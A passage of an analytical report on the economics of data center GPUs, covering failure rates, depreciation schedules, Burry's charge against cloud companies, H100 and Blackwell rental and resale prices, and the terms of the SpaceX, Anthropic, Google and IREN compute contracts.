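*ReviveMoE* (2026), however, reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. It doesn't specify what these percentages are a share of. If they are shares of servers with eight GPUs each, and every failure were one GPU, 3% to 7.5% of GPUs would fail each year. The real GPU rate would be lower, because other server parts also fail.

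Planning for 1% to 3% of GPUs to fail each year would fit this evidence much better than planning for 9%. IREN's cluster has 380 GPUs per IT megawatt. A 9% failure rate would mean replacing 34 GPUs per megawatt each year, while Delta's H100 rate would mean replacing three. Without replacements, 57% of the GPUs would still be working after six years at the 9% rate, and 95% at Delta's rate.

An owner may spend more on spare capacity than on replacements. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that needed 608 working GPUs at all times. Keeping the job available 99.9% of the time took 31 spare GPUs, or 5%, when each repair lasted 2.2 hours, but 2% when each lasted five minutes.

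### Why clouds retire GPUs that still work

Cloud companies have kept several generations of Nvidia GPUs for much longer than five years, according to the withdrawal dates collected in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026). Google and Microsoft both withdrew the K80 at about seven years. Microsoft withdrew the V100 in September 2025, at eight, and Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, at nine. Zeoli says none of these GPUs were withdrawn because they had stopped working.

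These ages are for GPU models, and many individual GPUs were younger, because clouds keep buying a model after it first appears. A cloud can also keep offering a model after most of its GPUs are gone. The dates show that GPUs can last seven to nine years, but not how many did.

The opposite claim, that data center GPUs last only one to three years, rests on much weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* traces it to an investor's post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect, whose identity the outlet couldn't verify. The architect blamed heavy use, with GPUs busy 60% to 70% of the time. Zeoli reports that Alphabet's head of infrastructure has since said its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs run at full utilization.

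Owners usually retire chips because something better could use the same space and power. Goedecke, a software engineer, gives the example of the Titan supercomputer, which its operators shut down in favor of Summit even though it could have kept running. He also cites a claim that Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. If that's right, an owner that can't get more electricity could do two and a half times as much work by replacing its A100s with B100s, even if the A100s still run.

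That only works if the building can support the new machines. A hall built for air-cooled A100s may not have the cooling for newer racks, so its owner may do better to keep the A100s. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes this to power constraints and older infrastructure. Loss of software support can also end a chip's useful life. In August 2025, a new version of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, dropped support for the V100's generation.

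### What the accounts assume

When a company buys a server, it spreads the price over the server's book life and records part of it as an expense each year. This yearly expense is called depreciation. Most large owners use the straight-line method, which makes the expense the same every year.

*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists the depreciation periods in the latest annual reports of five big GPU buyers. Bizety's *GPU Depreciation* adds the period for Nebius, another neocloud.

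| Company | Book life of servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years; five for some | Cut some from six to five in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Raised from four to six in 2022 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | Raised from four to six in 2023 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Raised most to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five to six in January 2023 |
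| Nebius | Four years | – |

The companies don't report a separate life for GPUs. Their figures cover servers in general, including ordinary machines that store files and run websites. Six years may be reasonable for those machines but too long for GPUs. Amazon uses two lives, which suggests that it sees a difference. It used three years for its servers until 2020, then lengthened that in steps to six. When it cut the life of some servers back to five years, it cited the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation in 2025 and reduced its net income by $1.0 billion.

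Meta lengthened the book life of its hardware on the same day that Amazon shortened the book life of some of its own. Meta's change cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share. Both companies were buying similar hardware for similar work, so well-informed owners can evidently choose different book lives for similar technology.

Bizety thinks Nebius's four-year figure is more realistic, because Nvidia brings out a new generation every two to three years. It also infers that IREN regards GPUs as three-year assets, since some of IREN's financing runs for 36 months. That inference is weak, because a lender may want its money back well before the equipment is worn out or obsolete.

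### What a longer book life does to profit

IREN's servers for Microsoft cost $29.0 million per IT megawatt. Assuming they are worth nothing at the end, yearly depreciation is that cost divided by the book life:

- Three years: $29.0 million ÷ 3 = $9.67 million
- Five years: $29.0 million ÷ 5 = $5.80 million
- Six years: $29.0 million ÷ 6 = $4.83 million

IREN expects to keep 85% of the contract's revenue after direct running costs, or about $8.24 million a year per IT megawatt. Spreading the data center's $15.0 million cost over 15 years takes off another $1.0 million a year. The next table shows the remaining profit before interest, tax and head office costs.

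| Book life of servers | Cash after running costs | Depreciation, servers and data center | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $8.24m | $10.67m | −$2.43m |
| Five years | $8.24m | $6.80m | $1.44m |
| Six years | $8.24m | $5.83m | $2.41m |

The same cluster makes a loss if it is depreciated over three years and a healthy profit if it is depreciated over six, but the cash is identical in every row. IREN pays for the servers when it buys them, and Microsoft's payments don't depend on IREN's accounting. Depreciation only affects how much of the cost is charged against each year's profit. Income tax may not depend on the book life either, because tax law has its own schedules for deducting equipment.

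Over the five years of the contract, a three-year life and a five-year life give the same total profit, about $7.2 million per megawatt. The three-year method shows losses for three years and then a profit of $7.24 million in each of the last two, after the servers are fully depreciated. A six-year life gives about $12.1 million. The extra $4.8 million appears because one-sixth of the servers' cost is still on the books when the contract ends. IREN would then need to earn at least that much from the old servers, after running costs, or record a loss.

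Retiring servers early makes that loss larger. If an owner depreciates its servers over six years but scraps them after three, it has to write off the remaining $14.5 million per megawatt at once. The owner spent the cash years earlier, but shareholders who relied on its reported profits would find out only then that those profits had been too high.

### Burry's charge and the replies

In November 2025, Burry, who became famous for betting against the American mortgage market before the 2008 crisis, wrote on X that the big cloud companies were understating depreciation by extending the useful lives they assign to their equipment. He called this one of the more common frauds of the modern era. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and that by 2028 this would inflate Oracle's earnings by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%.

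Burry argued that because Nvidia releases new chips every two or three years, a company buying huge numbers of them shouldn't be lengthening the book lives of its computing equipment. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta did all use longer book lives in 2025 than in 2020, although Amazon had already shortened some of its own, for much the same reason Burry gave.

The claim that a two-year release schedule gives GPUs a two-year useful life is much harder to defend. A new chip makes an old one less competitive, but the old one can still earn money at a lower price. In a memo to analysts later that month, Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because that matches how long the chips last and how heavily they are used. It pointed to A100s that were still running at high utilization. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC that his company's A100s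 were fully booked.

Burry answered that a chip can be in use without being profitable. He compared old GPUs to the old planes that airlines keep for busy holidays, which add little to profit. This distinction weakens every reply that relies on utilization alone, because an owner will run an old GPU as long as the rent exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep, even if the rent will never cover its purchase price.

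So the dispute depends on how much old GPUs earn, and the evidence so far supports the companies. Zeoli calculates that a six-year-old A100 still rents for about three times what it costs to run. But the A100 is only one model, and its later years coincided with a severe shortage of computing power. Burry's estimate depends mostly on the far larger number of GPUs bought since 2023, none of which is six years old yet.

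How much a company understates depreciation depends heavily on how long its GPUs really last. If they last three years and the company assumes six, it records only half the depreciation it should in the first three years. If they last five, it records a sixth too little. On the evidence so far, five years looks easier to defend than three or six, in which case Burry would be right that companies understate depreciation but would be exaggerating the amount. That evidence doesn't support the word "fraud". The companies publish their book lives and the effect of major changes on profit, so an investor who prefers three years can redo the calculation.

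Zeoli's own objection is that straight-line depreciation spreads a GPU's cost evenly over its life, although the GPU earns more in its early years. He estimates that an H100 bought in 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, will bring in about $101,000 after running costs over six years, half of it in the first two. Straight-line depreciation charges $6,667 every year, so the GPU looks very profitable when new and much less so later. He prefers sum-of-years-digits depreciation, which charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year (about $11,400), 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth (about $1,900).

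The choice matters most when a company is growing quickly, because most of its GPUs are in their highest-earning years. In Zeoli's model, straight-line depreciation equals 31% of the cash generated by a fleet that grows by 50% a year, and 40% once growth stops. Profit would therefore fall by nine percentage points as a share of that cash, even if no GPU broke and no company changed its book life.

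But his example uses each year's short-term rental prices, which fell steeply after 2023. An owner with a fixed-fee lease collects about the same amount every year until the lease ends, so equal yearly depreciation suits that period well. If the lease lasts five years and the GPUs are depreciated over six, the depreciation schedule is doubtful only for the sixth year, after the lease has ended.

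## How fast a GPU's rental and resale price falls

The price of a one-year H100 rental fell by about a fifth a year from early 2023 to October 2025, then rose almost 40% in five months. Resale prices have fallen much further, and a V100 now sells for less than 1% of its launch price. Some of these prices seem to support the view that GPUs last three years, and others the view that they last eight. Separating the effect of newer chips from the effect of a shortage helps reconcile these prices.

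### Economic depreciation

Economic depreciation is the fall in an asset's market value, or in the rent it can earn, as it ages. It depends on what other people will pay, whereas a book life is the owner's own estimate. If a GPU loses the same fraction of its price, *d*, every year, then:

Price after *t* years = starting price × (1 − *d*)^*t*

Working backwards from two known prices gives the yearly rate:

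*d* = 1 − (later price ÷ starting price)^(1 ÷ *t*)

A GPU that falls from $10,000 to $2,500 in four years has lost about 29% a year.

Resale prices usually fall faster than rents because a buyer pays for the rent a GPU will earn after electricity and upkeep, and an older GPU has fewer earning years left. Running costs also take a larger share of the rent as it falls. If the rent halves from $2.00 an hour to $1.00 while running costs stay at $0.40, the owner's margin drops 63%, from $1.60 to $0.60.

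Measuring depreciation strictly means comparing GPUs of different ages on the same day. Price indices follow one model over time, so a rise in the whole market can hide the effect of ageing. For example, the index publisher Silicon Data found that the rent on a B200 for immediate use rose 28% between May and November 2026. Rents on H100s and A100s rose much less, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The older GPUs were still losing value relative to the B200, even though rents were rising overall.

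### Newer chips and scarce capacity

An old GPU does as much work in an hour as it did when it was new, so its rent follows the market price of that work. Newer chips push the price down because they do the work more cheaply. Growing demand pushes it up when owners can't add capacity fast enough. If the scarcity premium is the ratio between what customers pay for the work and what it costs to do on new chips, then:

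Old GPU's rent = work per hour × cost of that work on new chips × scarcity premium

If new chips halve the cost of a computation every two years and the premium doesn't change, each year's cost is 1 ÷ √2, or 0.707, of the previous year's, so the old GPU's rent falls about 29% a year. A GPU that rents for $3.00 an hour when new would rent for $2.12 after one year, $1.50 after two and $1.06 after three.

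Now suppose a worsening shortage keeps the rent at $3.00 for all three years. Because chips keep improving during that time, the premium must grow to 2.8 times its original level to hold the rent there. If the premium then returns to its original level, the rent drops immediately to $1.06, so the shortage delays the 65% fall but doesn't reduce it.

The cost of work on new chips also depends on their purchase price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in April 2026, describes memory prices heading for four or five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some owners delayed or abandoned new clusters. This helped old GPUs hold their value, because replacements became more expensive and fewer of them arrived. The 29% rate is therefore only an illustration, and the true rate can be much lower in a year when hardware prices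 jump.

### What used cards sell for

The best-documented resale prices come from *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a cluster the researchers built from second-hand V100s. They tracked eBay listings for the 16-gigabyte V100, launched in May 2018, and the 40-gigabyte A100, launched in May 2020. They also give a second-hand price for the H100, which cost roughly $32,000 new in 2024.

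| GPU | Starting price | Price in March 2026 | Total fall | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16GB | $10,000 at launch | $60 | 99.4% | 48% |
| A100, 40GB | $12,000 at launch | $1,900 | 84.2% | 27% |
| H100 | About $32,000 in 2024 | $18,500 | 42% | About 24% |

The A100's rate is close to the 29% in the invented example, but the V100's is much worse. Cao and colleagues think GPUs lose value faster as they age, and they fitted a curve with that shape to the listings. On their curve, an A100 has lost only 8% of its price after three years, 27% after four and 58% after five.

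The early part of that curve offers an owner little reassurance, because there are no listings from the first three or four years, when large data centers were still using the cards. The curve just connects the launch price to the earliest second-hand price. Its almost perfect fit probably reflects how few data points there are.

Their own purchase prices are better evidence. They bought V100s for $215 each in May 2024 and $170 in July. By March 2026, the same cards cost $50 to $60, a fall of about 50% a year. H100 rents rose steeply in the last five months of that period, so the shortage evidently did not help V100 prices.

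The parts of the cluster other than the GPUs seem to have gone up in value. In 2024, the whole cluster cost about $32,000, including roughly $25,600 for the 128 GPUs. In March 2026, a copy would have cost about $22,000, including $7,680 for the GPUs. The cost of the servers, memory and network equipment rose from about $6,400 to $14,300, perhaps because of the memory shortage.

Listings for single cards are a poor guide to the value of a large fleet, because big buyers may not have paid the launch price and sellers don't always get what they ask. The price also depends on the version of the card. In another comparison, Cao and colleagues price a used A100 at $5,800, three times the figure in the table, presumably because it's the version with 80 GB of memory.

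Old cards are cheap partly because a card's price is only a small part of the cost of using it. Per dollar spent on hardware, the used V100s produced about 35 times as much output as a new B200 system when running a small model, and about three times as much with a larger one. This overstates the V100s' advantage, because it counts the cost of only their GPUs but of the whole B200 system. But the V100s used far more energy for each piece of text, so they were cheaper overall only where electricity was cheap.

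### H100 rents since 2023

Rents are more useful than resale prices to an owner that plans to keep its cluster running, and the H100 has the longest good record of rental prices. Each month, SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 buyers and sellers of compute what they pay or charge, then checks the answers against actual deals, some of which it arranged. The table shows the middle of the survey's range for one-year contracts. It also shows a broader SemiAnalysis index, which, according to the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, combines the survey with prices collected from many clouds and gives hyperscalers the most weight. Both are in dollars per GPU-hour.

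| Period | One-year contract | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.98 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.35 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.00 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.95 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | – |

The one-year price fell 44% from early 2023 to October 2025, or about 21% a year. It then rose 38% in five months, returning to its level of two years earlier. Most people in the market had expected it to keep falling as owners installed Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the B200 and GB300), which compute much more cheaply.

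SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal mainly to demand for coding agents, image and video generation, and openly available models. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter. By March, it was almost impossible to rent an H100 for any length of time, and some renters were subletting parts of their clusters.

If new chips had halved the cost of computing every two years since early 2023 and scarcity had not changed, a one-year H100 contract would have cost about $1.08 an hour by April 2026. The actual price was more than twice that. Rents alone don't show whether the shortage had become much worse than in 2023, when GPUs were already scarce, or the cost of computing had fallen more slowly than assumed here.

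H100 rental prices have moved up and down since then without a clear trend. Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, priced the H100 at $2.69 an hour in early August 2026 and $3.28 on September 7, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). That day, an H200 cost $4.56 and a B200 $6.75. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an H100 price of $2.74 in mid-October, based on an index of completed rentals from neoclouds. Four years after its launch, the H100 cost nearly as much as a one-year renter had paid in late 2023.

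### Why rental indices disagree

In July 2026, renting an H100 cost between $1.38 an hour on a small marketplace and $12.29 an hour from a hyperscaler, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). Google's list price was about $11.06. Hardly any lab renting thousands of GPUs would pay that, so an index built from list prices can be far from actual contract prices.

List prices also react late to changes in demand. Clouds that rent by the hour tend to change their prices only when they are nearly full or have too many idle machines, while contract prices change with each negotiation. This could explain why the composite index barely moved between October 2025 and March 2026 while the one-year price rose by more than a third.

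Even two indices of short-term prices can look very different. An unofficial guide, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, compares how Ornn and Silicon Data tracked H100 prices in spring 2026. Ornn's index jumped to about $3.20 and fell sharply, while Silicon Data's rose gently, yet both ended May at about $2.64. Someone who looked only at Ornn's peak would have thought the H100 was gaining value fast.

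The survey of one-year contracts is the most relevant of these to fixed-fee leases, because most GPU rentals by value are under contracts of at least six months. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the market, since it arranges rentals, advises lenders and sells the full version of its data. Its prices also assume that the customer pays about a quarter in advance.

### What longer contracts imply about future rents

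Comparing short and long contracts for the same GPU gives a rough idea of how fast people expect its rent to fall. In July 2026, a GB300 cost $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a six-year fixed-price contract, according to Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*. For six one-year contracts in a row to average $4.00, the one-year price would have to fall about 22% a year, reaching $2.00 in the sixth. If the owner discounts later income at 10% a year, the price would have to fall about 25% a year.

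Those rates are probably a little too high as a forecast. An owner that rents by the year risks a price collapse, and Nishball and colleagues think it should expect to earn slightly more on average in return. Six-year customers also tend to be large and creditworthy, so part of their lower price may be an ordinary discount. But a gap this large would be hard to explain if owners expected the one-year price to stay at $6.75.

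The increases in 2026 fit the same pattern. Between May and November, the price of renting a B200 rose 28% for immediate use, 22% on a 12-month contract and only 14% on a 24-month contract. If the two contracts started at similar prices, the implied price of the second year rose by only about 6%, so most of the increase was in what customers paid to get GPUs soon.

Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million per megawatt-year, more than twice as much as any of the five-year contracts it examined. Part of the gap exists because companies signed the longer contracts before rents rose.

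Nvidia has started to guarantee some neoclouds a minimum price for their GPUs, which is another indication of what prices the industry considers safe to assume. In an illustrative schedule from Nishball and colleagues, the guaranteed price for a GB300 starts at $3.68 an hour and averages $2.36 over six years, equivalent to a steady fall of about 18% a year. They expect most neoclouds to negotiate a higher floor. They also warn that there is still no good market reference for a GPU's value at the end of a contract.

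### Why an installed rack is worth more than its cards

Someone who buys a used GPU on eBay still needs a server, a network, electricity, cooling and somewhere to put it. An owner with a working rack already has all of these. Suppose an old GPU rents for $1.50 an hour, costs $0.40 to run and takes up space in a data center that costs $0.50:

- Installed, with the space already paid for: ($1.50 − $0.40) × 8,760 = $9,636 a year
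- Loose, if the buyer has to rent space: ($1.50 − $0.90) × 8,760 = $5,256 a year

The second buyer also has to pay for the server and network out of that $5,256, so the same GPU can be worth far more where it is already installed than on the second-hand market.

*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) argues that owners rarely move a rack once they have installed it, so the value of old GPUs depends on the price of the next rental contract. The loan agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale support this argument. They bar the companies from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business and base how much each can borrow on its contracted revenue.

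This makes the 99.4% fall in the V100's price a bad estimate of what CoreWeave's or IREN's GPUs will be worth. The resale price of loose cards may still matter to them eventually. If an owner runs out of customers or needs the space for something else, it would have to remove its GPUs and sell them as loose cards, and a large owner selling thousands at once would probably get less than the eBay price.

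### What owners get when contracts end

The renewals reported in 2026 look very good for owners. SemiAnalysis says some customers renewed H100s at exactly the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some committed until 2028. CoreWeave's A100 contract into 2029 was also a three-year renewal. The company had raised its prices by about 25% the month before.

When a customer renews at the same rate, the GPU's rent hasn't fallen. But people hear more about customers who renew than about those who leave. For example, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX is offering them to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate of $6.53.

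You can't tell a renewal's price from its length. CoreWeave's A100s will have a customer until nine years after Nvidia launched the model, but an owner with an old building might accept a low rent to secure a customer for three more years.

Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle publish cloud prices for every generation of accelerator they still operate, including some from 2014 and 2016. Cape Fear Advisors compared nine pairs of consecutive generations on these lists and found that the newer generation had a lower price in only one pair. Newer chips usually cost more per hour, as expected, since they do more work. The lists don't show how many customers pay the listed price.

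The lowest rent an owner should accept is the amount it would save by switching the GPUs off, which is about $0.44 per GPU-hour in the cost estimate for IREN's GB300s.

That floor is right only if the rack would otherwise be empty or idle. When power is scarce, the owner might be able to put newer GPUs in the same space, in which case the old ones have to earn at least what the space would otherwise bring in. High demand for power can therefore raise the minimum rent on old GPUs and lead an owner to scrap them sooner.

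The most a customer should pay to rent an old GPU is what it would cost to get the same work done another way. If a new GB300 costs $3.33 an hour to supply and does twice as much work as the old GPU, a customer that can build its own cluster shouldn't pay more than about $1.67 an hour for the old one. It might pay extra to avoid waiting for a new data center or owning the machines. In a severe shortage, that extra can be large, because the customer may have no other way to get capacity for a year or more.

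Many of the biggest customers can use their own data centers instead of renting. CoreWeave's largest customer in 2025 was Microsoft, which CoreWeave also lists as a competitor. Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on capital investment in its 2026 financial year. At that scale, it can compare the price of each renewal with the cost of doing the work itself, so CoreWeave can't assume Microsoft will renew at the old price.

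### The price cuts of late 2026

Contract prices for renting the B300 and GB300, which are among the newest GPUs, fell 10% in November 2026, according to SemiAnalysis data cited in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). It was the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts. SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its large customers already paid. Ornn's index for the B300 fell 24% from mid-October to the end of November.

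More GPUs were becoming available. Nvidia was helping several neoclouds bring more than 600 megawatts into use, mostly on contracts of one to three years, and new American export rules had left about 300 megawatts without its foreign customers. For most of 2026, large labs had taken nearly all new capacity on five-year contracts, leaving so little for shorter ones that a handful of desperate customers could set the price. SemiAnalysis therefore regards the fall in price as a sign that the market is working normally again, not as a result of weaker demand.

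Other index publishers agreed that the change was small. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, quotes Ornn's head of markets, who saw a one-time dip when the export rules arrived, and Silicon Data's head of research, who saw no effect on demand. Ornn's hourly price for the B200 still rose from $6.38 to $8.92 over the three months to early December. SemiAnalysis recorded a smaller rise, from $5.52 to $6.62.

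Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that prices were falling only for clusters of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer with less demanding networks, while large, tightly connected clusters were still becoming more expensive. SpaceX rents out large clusters, so he has an interest in saying this. But he was also asking other companies to rent him GB300s immediately, which would be unlikely if there were a general surplus.

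Demand also shows some signs of weakening. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers see startups trying to offload capacity they had committed to. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, finds that customers' spending on AI has slowed sharply because the price of using models has fallen, even as GPU rents rose over the year. JPMorgan expects AI chip shipments to grow by 43%, from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. If the slowdown in spending continues while shipments grow that fast, the scarcity premium will be hard to sustain.

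### Would old GPUs keep their value after the shortage?

Stephen Balaban, the chief technology officer of the neocloud Lambda, thinks the high rents of 2026 show that GPUs stay useful for longer than the six years over which companies usually depreciate them. He said that people who predicted only three or five years had been completely wrong. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* replies that rents on older GPUs would be much lower if coding agents such as Claude Code hadn't become popular in 2026. Companies that rent out GPUs have no special knowledge of whether another product like that will come along.

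The reply is right about what the rents can prove, but it leaves open how long a GPU would stay worth running without a shortage. The GB300 allows a rough estimate. It is worth running only while its rent covers its running costs of $0.44 an hour. If someone else would pay the full cost of its data center space, which is $0.59 per GPU-hour, the rent has to cover $1.03 an hour.

The next table starts from the July 2026 one-year price of $6.75 and assumes that the end of the shortage halves every year's rent, which lowers the starting price to $3.38. At the 29% rate, computing costs halve every two years. The 21% rate is how fast one-year H100 prices fell each year between early 2023 and October 2025.

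| Starting rent | Yearly fall | Years until rent is below $0.44 | Years until rent is below $1.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | 21% | 11.6 | 8.0 |
| $6.75 | 29% | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| $3.38 | 21% | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| $3.38 | 29% | 5.9 | 3.4 |

If rent falls 29% a year, an extra 50% drop takes two years off a GPU's working life, whether it comes in the first year or the fourth. The shortage raises the owner's income while it lasts, but it extends the GPU's life only if it lasts past the point when the owner would otherwise have switched the GPU off.

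So a GPU can still have a working life of about six years once the shortage ends, but only if the building has no better use or chips improve more slowly than in the 29% case. If chips improve quickly and the space has a good alternative use, the GPU is worth replacing after three and a half years, close to the working lives that Burry proposed. The two longest lives in the table are doubtful because there is little evidence of how well large numbers of GPUs work after nine years.

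The estimate also ignores differences between owners. MBI Deep Dives cites figures from Aravolta, which monitored a fleet of identical GPUs and found that their effective depreciation varied by 30% to 45% depending on which customer used them. A rent index shows what the average H100 earns, but a particular owner's GPUs may depreciate considerably faster or slower than average.

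## What the contracts pay and how long they bind

Microsoft pays IREN about $2.91 an hour for each GB300. Google pays SpaceX $11.46 an hour for each GPU, though those GPUs are probably no better. Microsoft must pay for five years, while Google can leave at the end of March 2027, after six months at the full fee. Owners charge more for shorter commitments, but that explains only part of the price gap.

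A contract's stated term can be much longer than its binding period, which is the time before a party can leave without penalty, including any notice period. In IREN's contract with Microsoft, both the stated term and the binding period are five years. SpaceX's contracts have stated terms that run until 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice after a short initial period.

The table compares the main contracts. Cape Fear Advisors worked out several of the unit prices from company filings. Reflection AI is a startup that develops open-source models.

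| Owner and customer | Capacity | Fee | Stated term | Binding period | Prepayment | Unit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX–Anthropic, June 2026 terms | About 325,000 Nvidia GPUs of several generations | $1.25bn a month | To May 2029 | About six months | None reported | $5.27 per GPU-hour |
| SpaceX–Anthropic, October 2026 terms | Not reported | About $3.1bn a month from December | Into 2029 | To April and May 2027 | None reported | Unknown |
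| SpaceX–Google | About 110,000 Nvidia GPUs | $920m a month | To June 2029 | To end of March 2027 | None reported | $11.46 per GPU-hour |
| SpaceX–Reflection AI | GB300s, number not reported | $150m a month | To end of 2029 | About six months | None reported | Unknown |
| IREN–Microsoft | 200 IT megawatts, 76,000 GB300s | $1.94bn a year | Five years | Five years | About a third of GPU cost | $2.91 per GPU-hour, or $9.7m per IT megawatt-year |
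| IREN–Nvidia | About 60 facility megawatts | About $680m a year | Five years | Probably five years | Not reported | $18.2m–$18.7m per IT megawatt-year |
| IREN's recent three-year contracts | Not reported | Not reported | Three years | Probably three years | 45–55% of GPU cost | Over $20m per IT megawatt-year |
| Nscale's contracts, on average | Not reported | Not reported | Five years or more | Probably the same | Not reported | $13.45m per megawatt-year |
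| CoreWeave's short contracts | Not reported | Not reported | Three to six months | Probably the same | Not reported | About $40m per megawatt-year |

In the table, "probably" marks contracts whose exit clauses Cape Fear Advisors hadn't read. The firm used the contracts' stated terms instead, so some of those customers may be freer to leave than the table indicates.

### SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX and Anthropic have changed their deal several times since they announced it. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, traces the changes through both companies' filings. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic said it would take all of Colossus 1, which it described as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed the fee of $1.25 billion a month and added part of Colossus 2. Its final prospectus, in June, put the total at about 325,000 GPUs:

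$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 GPUs × 730 hours) = $5.27 per GPU-hour

Under the May filing that Willison quoted, either side could leave on 90 days' notice. By June, the terms also required both sides to wait three months before giving notice, so neither could leave before about early November. Elon Musk described the arrangement on X as a 180-day lease and wrote, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's."

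A short term let SpaceX take the GPUs back for its own models. It also helped SpaceX answer staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who asked whether it had considered filing the agreements publicly. A company must file a contract if its business substantially depends on it. SpaceX replied that it didn't depend on these agreements because either side could end them without penalty and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". That was a reasonable claim during a shortage, but it was also a forecast about a market that had reversed direction only months earlier.

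The figures in Anthropic's own prospectus, filed on October 26, are much larger. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. A late-September draft had put the ceiling at $84.5 billion, 凤凰网 reported. There are now at least two agreements. Ending either one takes 90 days' notice, which neither company can give until January 2027 on one and March 2027 on the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May.

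The end date of Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX is unclear. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that payments of $3.1 billion a month would reach $120.5 billion between late July and early December 2029, depending on how much Anthropic paid while SpaceX was still adding capacity. If the agreements still end in May 2029, as they did under the June terms, Anthropic would leave between $5.8 billion and $18.75 billion of the total unspent, which the words "up to" allow.

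Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many GPUs the new fee covers, so nobody outside the two companies can calculate the hourly price per GPU. The fee rose by $1.85 billion a month, and SpaceX had planned to add at least 220,000 GB300s at Colossus 2. If Anthropic took exactly 220,000, it would pay $11.52 an hour for each, almost the same as Google pays. But SpaceX has other customers for those chips and needs some itself, so the match may be a coincidence.

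SpaceX's revenue supports the larger figures. An unnamed client, "Customer B", supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.03 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, relays a Bloomberg report that this client is Anthropic. The revenue from Customer B averages $1.68 billion a month, which is between the June and October fees, as expected if capacity was still growing. Anthropic's short-term computing also came to $5.0 billion that quarter, but neither company has confirmed that these are the same $5 billion.

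In November, Anthropic executives reportedly told analysts that the deal would not continue past the second quarter of 2027, according to the Serbian news item *Musk* (2026). Musk disputed this, saying that SpaceX would happily take the capacity back but that the opposite would happen. He said Anthropic would most likely ask for 10 gigawatts more, a figure that Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk*, also reports. That is about ten times the IT power that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in August.

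Anthropic's filings fit its executives' account better. The company wrote that it plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first, because SpaceX's monthly fee is higher than the average for any other supplier Anthropic names. Anthropic has also reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. But much of its replacement capacity depends on suppliers that still need financing or permits, and if those suppliers are late, Anthropic may have to keep paying SpaceX.

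### Why Google pays twice as much for each GPU

Google signed its contract on June 5, 2026, within weeks of Anthropic's. It pays $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, after a reduced fee over the summer, and gets about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs with processors and memory:

$920 million ÷ (110,000 GPUs × 730 hours) = $11.46 per GPU-hour

That is 2.17 times Anthropic's June price. The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute* reports that either side can give 90 days' notice of termination after December 31, 2026. Both customers made deals with the same owner in the same season and had a similar right to leave early, so the length of the commitment can't explain the price difference.

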